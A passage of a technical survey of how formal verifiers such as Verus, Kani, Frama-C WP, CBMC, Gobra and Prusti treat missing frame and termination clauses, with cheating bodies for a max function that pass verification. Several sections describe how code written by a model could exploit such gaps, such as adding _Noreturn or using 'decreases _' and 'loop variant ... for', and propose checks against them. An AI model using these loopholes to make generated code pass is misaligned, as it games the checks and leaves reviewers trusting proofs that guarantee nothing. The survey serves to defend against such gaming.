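Verus has less to do for frame conditions because Rust already restricts which code may write to memory. Each value has one owner, and other code can borrow it through a reference. Any number of shared references, written `&`, can exist at once, but by default they only allow reading. A mutable reference, written `&mut`, allows writing, and while it is in use, no other reference to the same data can be used. This rule is usually called "aliasing XOR mutability".

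The contract above gives `max` a shared reference, so Rust's compiler rejects the assignment `a[i] = 0` in the overwriting body as a type error, whatever the contract requires.

The rule also helps callers. *VerusBelt* (Hance, Elbeheiry et al., 2026) gives the example of a function with a shared reference x and a mutable reference y. The function reads the value at x, writes 20 through y, calls some other function, reads x again and asserts that the two values are equal. Verus proves this easily without using the other function's contract, because the types guarantee that y refers to different memory and that no call can change the value at x. In OpenJML, by contrast, a call to a method without a frame clause could change everything. When a Verus program passes [3, 9, 4] to max, Verus can prove that the result is 9, although nobody wrote a frame clause.

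If max receives a mutable reference to a vector, the protection disappears. In a contract, `old(a)` then refers to the vector before the call and `final(a)` to the vector afterwards. Suppose the postconditions require m to be the largest element of `final(a)`. This body satisfies them:

```
  a.clear();
  a.push(0);
  0
```

It empties the vector, adds a single 0 and returns 0, so [3, 9, 4] becomes [0]. A mutable reference to a vector also permits changes to its length, so this body needs no loop and is even simpler than the earlier overwriting body. Only the postconditions restrict how the function may change the vector.

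The author can fix this by changing `&mut` to `&`, which forbids every write to the vector, or by adding the postcondition that `final(a)` equals `old(a)`, which lets the body sort the vector if it then restores it. These fixes match the two readings of a frame condition. Other threads can't see the vector half sorted, because a mutable reference excludes all other references to it.

### Predicting the final value

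A verifier must reason about `final(a)` before the code that determines it has run. Hance and colleagues model a mutable reference as a current value and a prophecy variable, an unknown standing for the value when the borrow ends. Their example is a function that takes a mutable reference to a pair and returns a mutable reference to its first component. If the pair is (3, 9) and the caller writes 7 through the returned reference, the pair ends as (7, 9). The contract needs a clause stating that the second component's final value equals its current value. Without that clause, the contract would allow the function to replace the 9 before returning.

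Prophecy variables can produce contradictions if ghost code can use them freely. A program could compute "the final value of r, plus 1" in ghost code and store the result through r. The final value would then equal itself plus 1, the same contradiction as in bogus. VerusBelt prevents this by barring such ghost computations from depending on prophesied values, and the Verus guide documents the same restriction.

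The guide also bars these values from "decreases" clauses. If a loop increments a counter through a mutable reference on every pass, the final count minus the current count falls by 1 each time. But using that difference as a measure would assume that there is a final count, and so that the loop ends.

### Changes through a shared reference

Some Rust types allow writing through a shared reference, a feature called interior mutability. For example, a Mutex is a lock shared by several threads, and the thread that holds it can change the data inside. For such types, `&` in a function's header does not by itself guarantee that the data stay the same.

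Verus provides its own cell type for this purpose, PCell, and controls access to it with a permission called PointsTo. The permission exists only as ghost code and records the cell's current value. Reading the cell requires a shared reference to the permission, and writing requires a mutable one. The reader can therefore see from the permission's type whether a function can write to the cell, which the cell's own type doesn't show.

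The permission can also be inside a container called LocalInvariant, which guarantees some property of its contents. A function with only a shared reference to the cell and the container can open the container, take the permission, write to the cell and close the container. It only has to restore the guaranteed property. If that property is just that the array isn't empty, the function can replace [3, 9, 4] with [0].

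| What max receives | What the body may do to the caller's data |
|---|---|
| `&[i32]` | read it |
| `&mut Vec<i32>` | change it in any way that the postconditions allow |
| a shared cell and `&PointsTo` | read it |
| a shared cell and `&mut PointsTo` | change it in any way that the postconditions allow |
| a shared cell and a shared LocalInvariant | change it in any way that keeps the promised property |

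Callers remain safe in the last case because Verus lets them assume only the promised property about a closed container. Even if the array is provably [3, 9, 4] before the call, the caller's proof can't assume that afterward. The missing frame condition therefore makes the caller's proof harder, as it does in OpenJML.

### What VerusBelt proves

Framing by ownership is only as reliable as Verus's extensions to Rust's type system. VerusBelt proves that a large part of these extensions is sound, and the proof assistant Rocq has checked the proof. The proof covers shared and mutable references, threads, PCell, PointsTo, LocalInvariant and several more advanced types. Its main theorem is that a function with no arguments, return value or precondition never shows undefined behaviour, such as reading freed memory, if it passes the rules.

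The theorem does not guarantee termination, because an endless loop does not count as undefined behaviour. Hance and colleagues also leave "decreases" clauses and the erasure of ghost code out of their model, which corresponds to a version of Verus that compiles ghost types like ordinary ones. They point out that the real tool could have a bug that erases an infinite loop and so changes what the program does. In their model, the loop would remain, and execution would never reach the code whose proof depended on it.

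The 2023 paper covers part of this gap. Its small model separates ghost code from executable code, and the paper includes a proof that erasing the ghost code is valid. But the model has no mutable references, threads or interior mutability. Neither proof covers the solver or the part of Verus that translates Rust code into formulas for it.

### Kani requires a termination measure only on request

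Kani, another verifier for Rust, still has the default that Verus gave up. It normally unrolls loops pass by pass, which is impractical for a loop that may count down from the largest 64-bit number. An author can avoid the unrolling by giving the loop an invariant. Kani's *Loop Contracts* states that the resulting proof is partial unless the author also adds a `loop_decreases` clause, and shows the consequence with a loop that never changes x:

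```
while true { x = x; }
assert!(x >= 1);
```

With the invariant x >= 1, Kani replaces the loop by a single arbitrary pass:

```
assert x >= 1
x := any value with x >= 1
if true then
    x := x
    assert x >= 1
    assume false
assert x >= 1
```

The "assume false" line ends the path that stays in the loop. Normally a second path skips the "if" and continues to the final assertion. Here the condition is always true, so no path reaches the assertion, and it would pass even if it required x to be 0. The body of max, which loops forever, passes verification for the same reason.

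When the author adds `loop_decreases`, Kani records the measure at the start and end of the pass and checks that it has fallen. If the author leaves the clause out, Kani doesn't check that the loop terminates, just as Jessie didn't under its old default. Kani has no termination check for recursive functions and accepts only integer measures. Its documentation also lists known bugs, including conflicts when an inner and an outer loop both have a measure.

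## What does Frama-C check by default?

By default, Frama-C catches only one of the two cheating bodies for max. Its proof plug-in, WP, rejects the endless loop because a function must terminate unless its contract permits otherwise. WP accepts the body that overwrites the array because the contract has no frame condition to check it against.

Frama-C is an open-source tool from the French research institute CEA-List. Users write contracts in ACSL, the ANSI/ISO C Specification Language, inside C comments that begin with `/*@` or `//@`, so compilers ignore them. The WP plug-in, named after the weakest precondition, is separate from Jessie, the plug-in that accepted Pariente's endless loop in 2008. In WP, proof obligations are called goals.

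In ACSL, the contract for max is:

```
/*@ requires n > 0 && \valid(a + (0 .. n-1));
    ensures  \forall integer k; 0 <= k < n ==> a[k] <= \result;
    ensures  \exists integer k; 0 <= k < n && a[k] == \result;
*/
int max(int *a, int n);
```

The `\valid` condition requires the n elements starting at a to be usable memory, and `\result` is the returned value.

### What WP reports for each body

The tutorial in *WP Plug-in Manual* (Baudin, Bobot and colleagues, 2026), which covers version 33.0 of July 2026, starts with a function swap that exchanges the integers at two addresses. Its contract has two postconditions and no termination or frame condition. WP reports four goals and proves them all. Two are the postconditions, and the other two come from clauses that Frama-C adds by default, which require swap to terminate and not to end the whole program. No goal concerns the frame, so WP would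 still prove all four if the body also set a global variable to 0. The only warning concerns runtime errors such as invalid pointers, which WP assumes cannot happen unless the user adds checks with `-wp-rte`. Once the contract includes `assigns *a, *b`, WP also generates a frame goal for each of the two assignments through a pointer.

For max, the correct scan needs these annotations:

```
  int m = a[0], i = 1;
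  /*@ loop invariant 1 <= i <= n;
      loop invariant \forall integer k; 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m;
      loop invariant \exists integer k; 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m;
      loop assigns i, m;
      loop variant n - i; */
  while (i < n) { if (a[i] > m) m = a[i]; i++; }
  return m;
```

The last two annotations are the loop's frame and its termination measure. The table shows what WP should report, under the manual's rules, for this scan and for the cheating bodies if each loop has suitable invariants.

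| Body of max | Postconditions | Termination | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan, as above | proved | proved | no goal |
| Scan without `loop variant` | proved | not proved | no goal |
| Endless loop | proved | not proved | no goal |
| Call to max with the same arguments | proved | not proved | no goal |
| Overwriting loop with `loop variant n - i` | proved | proved | no goal |

The result in the second row differs from Dafny's, because Dafny would have inferred the termination measure. When a loop has no variant, WP tries to prove that no run that must terminate reaches the loop. Execution reaches the loop in `max`, so the proof fails even though the loop terminates.

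Frama-C's reference manual for ACSL contains a function `max` with the same frame gap. It returns the largest element of an array of floating-point numbers, and its contract has no `assigns` clause. The example explains loop invariants, so the omission does no harm in the manual, but anyone who reuses the contract will have the same gap. A few pages earlier, the manual gives a function `reset_array` that sets every element to 0. Its loop, followed by `return 0`, would satisfy the postcondition of `max`.

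### One line closes the frame gap

The missing clause is:

```
    assigns \nothing;
```

With this line in the contract, WP generates a goal for the assignment `a[i] = 0` in the overwriting body and cannot prove it. The scan still passes, because a function may change its own local variables.

WP is stricter here than ACSL, whose "modify" reading allows a body to sort the array and then restore it. Baudin and colleagues explain that WP checks whether each write falls inside the declared frame, which is sufficient but not necessary for satisfying the `assigns` clause. WP therefore rejects the sorting body. They suggest declaring a larger frame and adding the missing equalities as postconditions. For max, the contract would need `assigns a[0 .. n-1]` and a postcondition that every element equals its old value.

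### Where the warning appears

WP warns about missing frames with the message "Missing assigns clause (assigns 'everything' instead)". The warning does not appear for swap, although swap's first contract has no `assigns` clause. This is because WP issues the warning when it relies on a frame, not when it proves one, as the patch Blanchard (2021), in *[wp] Fixes default assigns, warn on assigns everything* shows. The patch also makes "everything" the default for loops without a `loop assigns` clause, so the warning appears at those loops. The patch does not show whether a call to a function without an `assigns` clause also triggers the warning.

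The warning is therefore a poor way to find a function body that overwrites the array. The correct scan triggers it without `loop assigns i, m`. The overwriting loop does not trigger it when given the accurate clause `loop assigns i, a[0 .. n-1]`. The body that stores 2,147,483,647 in `a[0]` and returns that number has no loop, so it doesn't trigger the warning either.

Leaving out a `loop assigns` clause makes correct code harder to prove but does not let a cheating body pass verification. In *WP*, a message to the Frama-C mailing list, Correnson (2013) explained this to a user whose search function would not verify. Without the clause, WP assumes that each pass may change everything, including the function's own parameters. In `max`, the loop ends when `i` reaches the current value of `n`, while the postcondition refers to the `n` that the caller passed. WP can no longer prove that these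 are equal. The author can add the clause, or an invariant such as `n == \at(n, Pre)`, which requires `n` to keep its initial value. If the contract contains `assigns \nothing`, the author needs the clause anyway, because WP cannot prove that a loop that may change everything assigns nothing.

For years the ACSL manual didn't explain what a missing `loop assigns` clause means, as Jochen (2011) pointed out in *suggest to explain semantics of missing loop assigns clause in Acsl manual*. The current edition leaves the assigned locations unspecified in that case, and each tool is expected to work out a large enough set.

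### Functions without a body

A C file often contains only a function's prototype (its declaration), with the body in another file or a library. If the prototype has no `assigns` clause, ACSL's rule is that the function may change anything. WP could then prove almost nothing in the caller after the call, so it has Frama-C generate a clause.

By default, Frama-C builds the clause from the function's parameters. Baudin and colleagues describe the result as best-effort and unsafe, and Frama-C prints a warning. According to the *Frama-C User Manual* (Correnson, Cuoq and colleagues, 2026), the generated clause has the status "don't know".

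This default can make two separate verification runs contradict each other. Suppose one file defines `max` to find the largest element and also set the global variable `balance` to 0. The contract has no `assigns` clause, so WP accepts the body. A second file contains a caller and sees only the prototype with its contract. The clause generated from the parameters doesn't include `balance`, so WP assumes the call leaves it unchanged and proves an assertion that it is still 100 afterward. When the program runs, `balance` is 0. Only the warning in the second run and the "don't know" status indicate a problem.

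The `acsl` and `safe` modes of `-generated-spec-mode` replace the guess with the assumption that the function may modify anything. The caller's assertion then fails, as it should. Neither mode gives `max` a frame condition to satisfy, because WP has `assigns` clauses generated only for functions without a body.

### Clauses for termination

ACSL has three clauses for termination. `terminates p` requires a function to terminate if p holds when it is called. `loop variant` gives the termination measure for a loop, and `decreases` gives one for a recursive function.

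The condition p is useful when stopping depends on the input. The ACSL manual gives the example of a function that adds 1 to every number in a linked list by following the links until they end. On a circular list, it never stops. Its contract can either exclude circular lists with a precondition, or allow them and require termination only if the list has an end. `terminates \false` removes the termination requirement but doesn't require the function to run forever.

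If a contract has no `terminates` clause, ACSL assumes `terminates \true`. The default is `terminates \false` for functions with the attribute `_Noreturn`, which marks C functions that never return. A model that may edit the C header could therefore add `_Noreturn` to max and use the endless loop as the body, leaving the ACSL comment untouched. A script that compares only the comments would miss the change. Writing `terminates \true` in the contract prevents this, because the defaults apply only when the clause is missing.

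Integer variants follow the loop rule for total correctness. For recursion, ACSL groups functions that can call each other, directly or indirectly, into a cluster. Every function in a cluster needs a `decreases` clause, and the measure must decrease at each call within the cluster.

WP also checks calls outside a cluster. If a function must stop under condition P and calls another that stops only under condition Q, WP has to prove that Q holds at the call whenever P held at the start. In an example from Baudin and colleagues, a function whose argument i is at most 0 calls f, which stops if i ≤ 0, and g, which stops if i > 0. WP proves termination for the call to f but not for the call to g. An endless helper marked `terminates \false` therefore fails this check, although a similar helper passes Verus's default check. For a call through a function pointer, WP assumes that the call might lead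 back to the caller and requires a `decreases` clause, unless an annotation lists the possible targets.

A measure does not have to be an integer. An author can write `loop variant e for R`, where R is a relation that compares the old and new values of e. Termination then depends on R being well-founded, meaning that it allows no infinite descending sequence. WP assumes this without proof, so by the manual's rules the following endless loop passes:

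```
//@ predicate always(integer x, integer y) = \true;

int max(int *a, int n) {
  /*@ loop assigns \nothing;
      loop variant 0 for always; */
  while (1);
  return 0;
}
```

WP only has to prove that `always(0, 0)` holds, which it does by definition. Adding `terminates \true` and `assigns \nothing` to the contract doesn't help, because the false assumption is in the loop's annotation. A pipeline that lets a model write variants should reject `for` in `loop variant` and `decreases` clauses, or have a person check each relation.

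### Options that change the termination check

Some opt-outs are set on the command line, so someone who reads only the contract will not see them. The table lists the options in version 33.0 that affect the check.

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| `-generated-spec-mode safe` | A missing `terminates` clause means "false" for functions without a body, and still means "true" for other functions |
| `-generated-spec-custom terminates:skip` | Frama-C generates no `terminates` clauses |
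| `-wp-prop="-@terminates"` | WP leaves out the termination goals |
| `-wp-variant-with-terminates` | WP checks a variant only for runs in which the function must terminate |

By default, Frama-C assumes that a library function without a `terminates` clause stops, so an endless loop in unverified code goes unnoticed. In `safe` mode, the caller's termination goal fails until the library function's contract includes the clause.

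The second and third options both remove the termination goal for max, and WP can then prove every remaining goal for the endless loop. An explicit `terminates \true` in the contract keeps the termination goal under the second option but not the third. Anyone who relies on a WP result therefore needs to see the exact command as well as the contract. Cuoq objected in 2008 to contracts whose meaning depends on such options.

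The `-wp-variant-with-terminates` option is for functions that stop only for some inputs. One of the manual's examples counts i down to 0, and its contract requires it to terminate if i ≥ 0. If i starts at −1, it moves away from 0, and the variant i is already negative. Without the option, WP tries to prove the variant for that case too and fails. The option has no effect on max if the contract requires max to terminate on every input.

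### How the termination default changed

WP did not always check termination. In the tutorial of Frama-C's *WP manual 18.0 Argon*, the same swap example produces two goals, one for each postcondition, while in the current manual it produces four.

The change took several releases. Frama-C (2021) announced the beta of version 24.0 on 4 November 2021. Frama-C's changelog for that version lists experimental support for `terminates` clauses, as well as options that let users claim that functions terminate without having to prove it.

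Until the end of 2021, WP ignored `decreases` clauses and warned that they were unsupported. The patch Blanchard (2021), in *[wp] Support decreases clause*, dated 21 December, replaced the warning with a goal for each recursive call. Version 25.0 included this change and added support for measures that use a relation other than the usual order on integers. Version 26.1 fixed how WP generated termination goals when some of the clauses were missing.

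The default changed in version 28.0, released before June 2024. WP began adding a `terminates` clause to every function that lacked one, and the developers removed the earlier options for claiming termination. Frama-C's *Latest News* lists both among the release's main changes. Termination had been the default in ACSL since at least 2008, so WP took about 15 years to apply that rule to contracts without the clause.

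### CBMC reads the same omission the other way

CBMC has the opposite default for frames and treats a missing `assigns` clause on a function as an empty frame. CPROVER's manual, in a copy from September 2022, gives the example of a function `sum` that adds two numbers and stores the total at the address `out`. Its contract contains `__CPROVER_assigns(*out)`. Without that clause, the frame is empty, and the correct body fails at the line that stores the total. Deleting the corresponding ACSL clause instead makes WP drop its frame goals, so the body may write anywhere.

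The difference also affects callers. If the contract of max has no `assigns` clause, a caller that passes [3, 9, 4] can prove in CBMC that the result is 9. In Frama-C, the ACSL rule gives the caller no information about side effects, so WP cannot prove the same assertion when it is given the body of max but no `assigns` clause.

CBMC is more lenient about termination. Its documentation describes a `decreases` clause for loops, which triggers the same kind of check as Kani's `loop_decreases`. Without the clause, CBMC doesn't check whether a loop with an invariant terminates, so it accepts the body of max that loops forever, as Kani does.

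| Clause left out | WP 33.0 | CBMC |
|---|---|---|
| Frame of a function with a body | anything may change | nothing outside the function's own memory may change |
| Frame of a loop | anything may change | CBMC infers the frame from the loop's body and checks it |
| Measure of a loop with an invariant | termination goal fails if execution can reach the loop | no termination check |

When the contract has neither clause, WP accepts the overwriting body of max and rejects the endless one, while CBMC does the reverse. A team that moves its contracts from CBMC to Frama-C therefore has to add `assigns \nothing` to every function that had no `assigns` clause. If it translates only the existing clauses, every contract will look complete, but some will allow writes to callers' data where CBMC would have rejected them.

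## What do separation-logic tools check by default?

Separation logic extends Hoare's logic to programs that use pointers. Verifiers built on it don't need a frame clause, because a function may access only the memory its precondition covers. Most of them don't check termination unless the user asks for it, so by default they accept the body of max that never terminates. Whether they accept the body that overwrites the array depends on how the postcondition describes the array.

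### Assertions about parts of memory

*Separation Logic* (Reynolds, 2002) introduces the logic with a program that reverses a linked list in place. While it runs, the program has one list of nodes already reversed and another still to be reversed, and it malfunctions if the two share any nodes. An invariant in Hoare's logic therefore needs an extra formula stating that they share none. If the program must also leave a third list unchanged, the invariant has to state that this list shares no nodes with either of the others. Every pair of lists has to be covered in this way, and ten lists make 45 pairs.

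Separation logic builds this separation into its assertions. A state consists of a store, which holds the values of variables, and a heap, which maps each memory address in use to its contents. A program that reads, writes or frees an address outside the heap aborts. Reynolds introduces four new forms of assertion about the heap, and two of them are enough to explain framing:

- The points-to assertion, x ↦ 3, holds if the heap consists of exactly one cell, at address x, and that cell contains 3.
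- The separating conjunction, P * Q, holds if the heap splits into two parts with no address in common, with P true of one part and Q true of the other.

Suppose x is 10 and y is 20, and the heap has two cells, with 3 at address 10 and 9 at address 20.

| Assertion | True of this heap? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| x ↦ 3 | no | the heap has a second cell |
| x ↦ 3 * y ↦ 9 | yes | each part has one of the cells |
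| x ↦ 3 and y ↦ 9 | no | each half requires the whole heap to be a single cell |
| x ↦ 3 * x ↦ 3 | no | cell 10 can't be in both parts |
| x ↦ 3 * true | yes | "true" holds for whatever is left over |

In the list example, the invariant now joins the two lists with a star, and a third list adds one more star, so there is no need to state separately that each pair of lists is disjoint.

### The frame rule

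Peter O'Hearn proposed the rule that makes the logic useful for framing:

```
if    {P} C {Q}
then  {P * R} C {Q * R}      provided C assigns to no variable in R
```

Take the command [x] := 4, which stores 4 in the cell at address x. A proof about that one cell extends to both cells by adding y ↦ 9 as R:

```
{x ↦ 3}          [x] := 4   {x ↦ 4}
{x ↦ 3 * y ↦ 9}  [x] := 4   {x ↦ 4 * y ↦ 9}
```

Afterwards cell 10 contains 4, and cell 20 still contains 9. The first triple doesn't mention y at all.

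Reynolds shows that the rule is unsound with an ordinary "and" in place of the star, because x and y might be the same address. If both are 10 and cell 10 contains 3, then "x ↦ 3 and y ↦ 3" is true before the command. The command stores 4 in that cell, so y ↦ 3 becomes false. With the star, the precondition implies that the addresses differ.

The proviso about variables is needed because an assignment can change which address an assertion refers to without touching any cell. For example, after y := 30, the assertion y ↦ 9 would refer to address 30.

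### Why the frame needs no clause

The rule works because, unlike in Hoare's original logic, a triple {P} C {Q} in separation logic also requires that C never abort when it starts in a state satisfying P. C aborts if it uses an address outside the heap, so the triple limits what C may touch.

Suppose a heap splits into a part h0, where P holds, and a part h1, where R holds. Reynolds proves the frame rule by comparing any run of C on the whole heap with the same steps on h0 alone. Those steps can't abort, since P holds for h0 and the triple rules out aborting. So none of them reads, writes or frees a cell in h1. When C stops, h1 is unchanged and R still holds for it.

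A command's footprint is the set of cells it uses. *Local Reasoning about Programs that Alter Data Structures* (O'Hearn, Reynolds and Yang, 2001) states, "The value of any other cell will automatically remain unchanged." Hongseok Yang later proved a completeness result for the frame rule. If all we know about a command is one valid triple, the frame rule and a few standard rules are enough to derive every other triple that follows from it.

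Omitting a cell from a precondition therefore has the opposite effect to omitting an `assigns` clause in Frama-C. The function may not use the omitted cell, so a correct body that needs it fails to verify. Since `max` doesn't need the cell that holds the global variable `balance`, its precondition would leave that cell out, and a body that sets `balance` to 0 would fail to verify.

This protection also covers runs that never end, because the first write outside the footprint makes the triple false. The "write" reading of a frame condition covers these runs too.

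### The postcondition decides what happens to the array

Unlike `balance`, the array itself has to be in the footprint of max. Write array(a, s) for the assertion that the cells from address a onwards contain the sequence s. If [3, 9, 4] starts at address 10, this is short for 10 ↦ 3 * 11 ↦ 9 * 12 ↦ 4. A good contract is:

```
  { array(a, s)  and  length(s) > 0 }
  m := max(a)
  { array(a, s)  and  m is the largest element of s }
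```

The name s stands for the same sequence in both places. The overwriting body starts with s = [3, 9, 4] and ends with [0, 0, 0] in memory, so array(a, s) is false at the end and verification fails. A looser contract has the same precondition and this postcondition:

```
  { for some s',  array(a, s')  and  m is the largest element of s' }
```

Now the overwriting body passes with s' = [0, 0, 0] and m = 0. The function gives the array back, but its contents can be anything. Both contracts have the same footprint, so the frame rule protects the rest of memory equally well under either.

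In this notation the author has to write something after the address, which makes the choice hard to overlook. Many tools separate the two matters. VerCors, a verifier for Java, C and other languages from the University of Twente, uses `Perm(x,1)` for full permission to read and write x, and a separate clause for the value of x. In VerCors' *Introduction*, a function that adds 1 to a global variable has this contract:

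```
requires Perm(x,1);
ensures  Perm(x,1) ** x == \old(x)+1;
```

The double star is the separating conjunction. Without the second half of the postcondition, the contract still looks tidy, but the function may return x with any value. A contract for max has the same gap if it returns only the permission for each element and requires m to be the largest, because the function may then change the elements.

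Fractional permissions can also repair the contract for max. Writing to an element requires the full permission, but any positive fraction is enough for reading. If max receives half of the permission for each element, the overwriting body fails verification at its first write. The caller keeps the other half, so it can still prove after the call that the array is [3, 9, 4]. As with the other repairs for max, whoever writes the contract must choose whether to allow code that sorts the array and then restores it. Half permissions rule out that code, while the contract with array(a, s) in both the precondition and postcondition allows it.

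### A loose contract for copying a tree

Reynolds gives an example in which a contract seems to return the data unchanged but doesn't. The procedure copytree copies a binary tree. Its input may share nodes, so that two pointers lead to the same subtree, and its contract is:

```
{ dag τ (i) }   copytree(i; j)   { dag τ (i)  *  tree τ (j) }
```

Here τ is the abstract value of the tree. The predicate dag τ (i) means that the nodes reachable from i represent τ, possibly with sharing, and tree τ (j) means that j is the root of a separate copy without sharing. The original still represents τ at the end, which seems to guarantee that it was not changed.

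Suppose i represents ((3 · 4) · (5 · 6)), and elsewhere in the program a pointer k points to the pair (5 · 6). The contract allows copytree to swap the contents of the two pairs and then swap the root's two pointers. Afterward, i still represents the same tree, but k now points to (3 · 4).

The real copytree does no such thing. Reynolds found the gap because the procedure calls itself on each subtree, and the proof of the second recursive call needs a fact that the first call might have destroyed. The recursive procedure was acting as its own caller, and the missing condition showed up there, as missing frames often do. His repair uses a variable p that stands for any property of the heap:

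```
{ p  and  dag τ (i) }   copytree(i; j)   { p  *  tree τ (j) }
```

Whatever was true of the original memory is still true of it afterwards, including what k points to. The array in max doesn't need this guarantee, because array(a, s) fixes the contents of every cell. Trees, lists and hash tables need it whenever another part of the program holds a pointer into them.

### Leaked memory and locks

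Suppose max makes a sorted copy of the array, returns the copy's last element and never frees the copy. The original array is intact, so this body satisfies the frame condition, but it still fails verification in the version of the logic described so far. The postcondition array(a, s) describes the entire heap that the function hands back, and the leftover copy makes that description false.

That strictness arises because P * Q does not imply P in Reynolds's logic, although "P and Q" implies P in ordinary logic. P describes a smaller heap than P * Q, so a proof can't leave a cell that is still allocated out of the postcondition. An author who doesn't mind leaks can add "* true" to the postcondition to cover the extra cells.

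In an earlier version of separation logic, an assertion that holds for some heap also holds for any larger one, as though every assertion ended in "* true". Logics that let code drop what it owns are called affine, and those that require it to account for everything are often called linear. Affine logics suit languages with garbage collection, where a program normally gets rid of memory by dropping its references to it. In a language like C, though, an affine logic lets max satisfy its contract even if it leaks memory on every call. Reynolds points out that the stricter version is also more expressive, since it can reason about explicit deallocation.

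Discarding resources is more serious when a program uses locks. In a concurrent separation logic, a thread that acquires a lock receives the memory the lock protects, along with a token for releasing it. Suppose a variant of max acquires a lock, scans the shared array, finds 9 and returns without releasing the lock. In an affine logic, the function can discard the token and the memory, so it still satisfies its contract. The next thread that tries to acquire the lock waits forever. If the logic proves only partial correctness, that thread doesn't violate its contract either, because it never returns.

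A linear logic prevents a proof from discarding the unused token, which would have to appear in the postcondition. It doesn't stop a thread from acquiring the lock and then looping forever.

### The endless loop still passes

Reynolds defines two kinds of triple, with curly brackets for partial correctness and square brackets for total correctness:

```
{P} C {Q}    from any state satisfying P:  C never aborts,
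             and if C stops, Q holds
[P] C [Q]    the same, and C has no infinite run
```

The loop `while true do skip` touches no memory, so it can't abort. As in Hoare's logic, it therefore satisfies {P} C {Q} for every P and Q, including the strict contract for max. The frame rule is valid for both partial and total correctness, so tools could switch to total correctness without losing it. But most tools use partial-correctness triples by default.

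The table gives each tool's default and the date of the documentation behind it.

| Tool | Default | How to get termination | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFast (C, Java, Rust) | partial correctness | `terminates` clause | April 2026 for the default, January 2018 for the clause |
| Viper (intermediate language) | partial correctness | `decreases` clause | undated |
| Gobra (Go) | partial correctness | `decreases` clause | May 2026 |
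| VerCors (Java, C, OpenCL) | partial correctness | VerCors attempts no termination proof | July 2026 |
| Prusti (Rust) | no panics, and partial correctness | no check, even for functions marked `pure` | May 2026 |
| Pulse (embedded in F*) | partial correctness | `decreases` on while loops | December 2025 for the default, March 2026 for the clause |

Viper, from ETH Zurich, is the engine behind Gobra, VerCors and Prusti. Viper's *Introduction* defines its guarantee in terms of the states that a run reaches, and the three front ends have the same default. VeriFast's *Introduction* likewise describes checking every state in which the function returns. The endless body of max never returns, so there is no such state to check. According to the slides *VeriFast Termination Checking* (2018), a user requests a termination check by adding the line `terminates` next to the precondition and postcondition.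 Without that line, VeriFast checks only partial correctness.

### Gobra's two kinds of "decreases"

Gobra's tutorial on termination demonstrates the default with an endless loop that verifies against the postcondition "false", like the function halt.

A second example has no cheating in it, only a slip. A binary search keeps two bounds, low and high, and compares the target with the element midway between them. If that element is too small, the correct code sets low to mid + 1. The faulty version sets low to mid. Searching [0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8] for 8, it goes through these values:

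| Pass | low | high | high − low |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

From the third pass on, nothing changes, so the search never returns. Without `decreases`, Gobra verifies the faulty code against a contract that fully describes the right answer. With `decreases high - low`, it reports that the function might not terminate.

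The `decreases` keyword takes several forms. When it appears alone, Gobra finds the measure itself, which works for functions without loops or recursion. An expression after the keyword is an explicit measure. An older edition of Gobra's tutorial also describes an "if" condition that limits the termination requirement to some inputs, much as ACSL's `terminates p` does. With `decreases _`, Gobra assumes without checking that the function terminates.

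That last form differs from Dafny's `decreases *`, although the two look alike. Dafny's star declares that a method might not stop, and every caller must then declare the same. Gobra's underscore declares that the function does stop, so callers may rely on it. By the tutorial's rules, the following code would verify:

```
// same preconditions and postconditions as max
// @ decreases _
func scan(a []int) (m int) { for { } }

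// @ decreases
func max(a []int) (m int) { return scan(a) }
```

Gobra reports success on max even though its contract requires termination and it hangs on every input. This is possible because Gobra assumes termination without proof wherever it sees the annotation `decreases _`. The tutorial calls the underscore dangerous but says it is legitimate when termination has been proved with another tool, or when a team is verifying a large codebase gradually and wants to postpone some functions. If a model writes the helper functions, a script should reject the underscore.

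### Pure functions in Prusti

Prusti has a gap that could affect the proofs themselves. Its contracts may call functions marked `#[pure]`, which are supposed to be deterministic, free of side effects and certain to terminate. According to Prusti's *Introduction*, the tool checks the first two properties but not termination. It also treats the body of a pure function as part of its contract. Now consider:

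```
#[pure]
fn odd(i: i32) -> bool { !odd(i) }
```

As an equation, this makes odd(i) equal to its own negation. If the verifier uses the equation in a proof, it can derive "false", and from that it can prove any postcondition of any function that mentions odd. Verus rejects its example function bogus to prevent this kind of contradiction. Pure functions can also run as ordinary code, so a reviewer looking only for suspicious proof annotations might miss one.

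Like Verus, Pulse has different termination rules for ordinary code and ghost code. According to F*'s *Loops & Recursion*, from a copy of the Pulse guide dated May 2024, ordinary code may run forever, but ghost code always terminates. Atomic operations, which no other thread can interrupt, also always terminate.

### Why many projects keep partial correctness

Some programs, such as web servers, are supposed to run forever. The useful requirement for them is a liveness property, meaning that something desirable eventually happens, such as every request getting a reply. A termination measure for the server's main loop can't express this, and a tool that required one would reject the program.

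Concurrency is a harder obstacle to proving termination, and many separation-logic tools exist to verify concurrent code. In a sequential program, whether a loop stops depends on the loop and the code it calls. A thread that waits for a lock by repeatedly checking it depends on another thread releasing the lock, and on the scheduler giving that thread time to run. No value inside the waiting loop shrinks from one check to the next. F*'s *Pulse Basics* lists both deadlock and endless loops among the things a verified program may still do.

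Even a partial-correctness proof can show that a concurrent program has no data races. Pulse's introductory example increments two integers in parallel. Its precondition joins the two references with a star, so they must be different cells and neither thread can interfere with the other. VerCors rules out data races in the same way. Proofs about permissions take effort, though, and VerCors' documentation recommends OpenJML or KeY to people who only want to verify sequential algorithms.

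The third reason is the mathematics behind the most expressive logics. F*'s *Pulse* describes Iris as the state of the art in concurrent separation logic, and Pulse's logic borrows from it. Iris is a framework for stating and proving theorems about programs in the proof assistant Rocq. It is affine, and its standard notion of a verified program is partial correctness.

Programs can store functions in memory, and a lock can protect data that includes other locks, so defining what an assertion means can easily become circular. Iris avoids this circularity with step-indexing, which defines what an assertion means for the next n steps by referring only to smaller numbers of steps. This suits partial correctness because a wrong result or a memory error always shows up after a finite number of steps. No finite number of steps can reveal non-termination, since the first n steps of an endless run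 look like those of a slow program that eventually finishes.

Step-indexing also gives proofs a convenient but circular-looking shortcut. To prove a statement, one may assume that it holds one step later. For the endless loop, the proof is short:

1. Assume that, after one step, the loop satisfies {P} loop {Q}.
2. Run the loop for one step. It becomes the same loop again.
3. The assumption now applies, so {P} loop {Q} holds.

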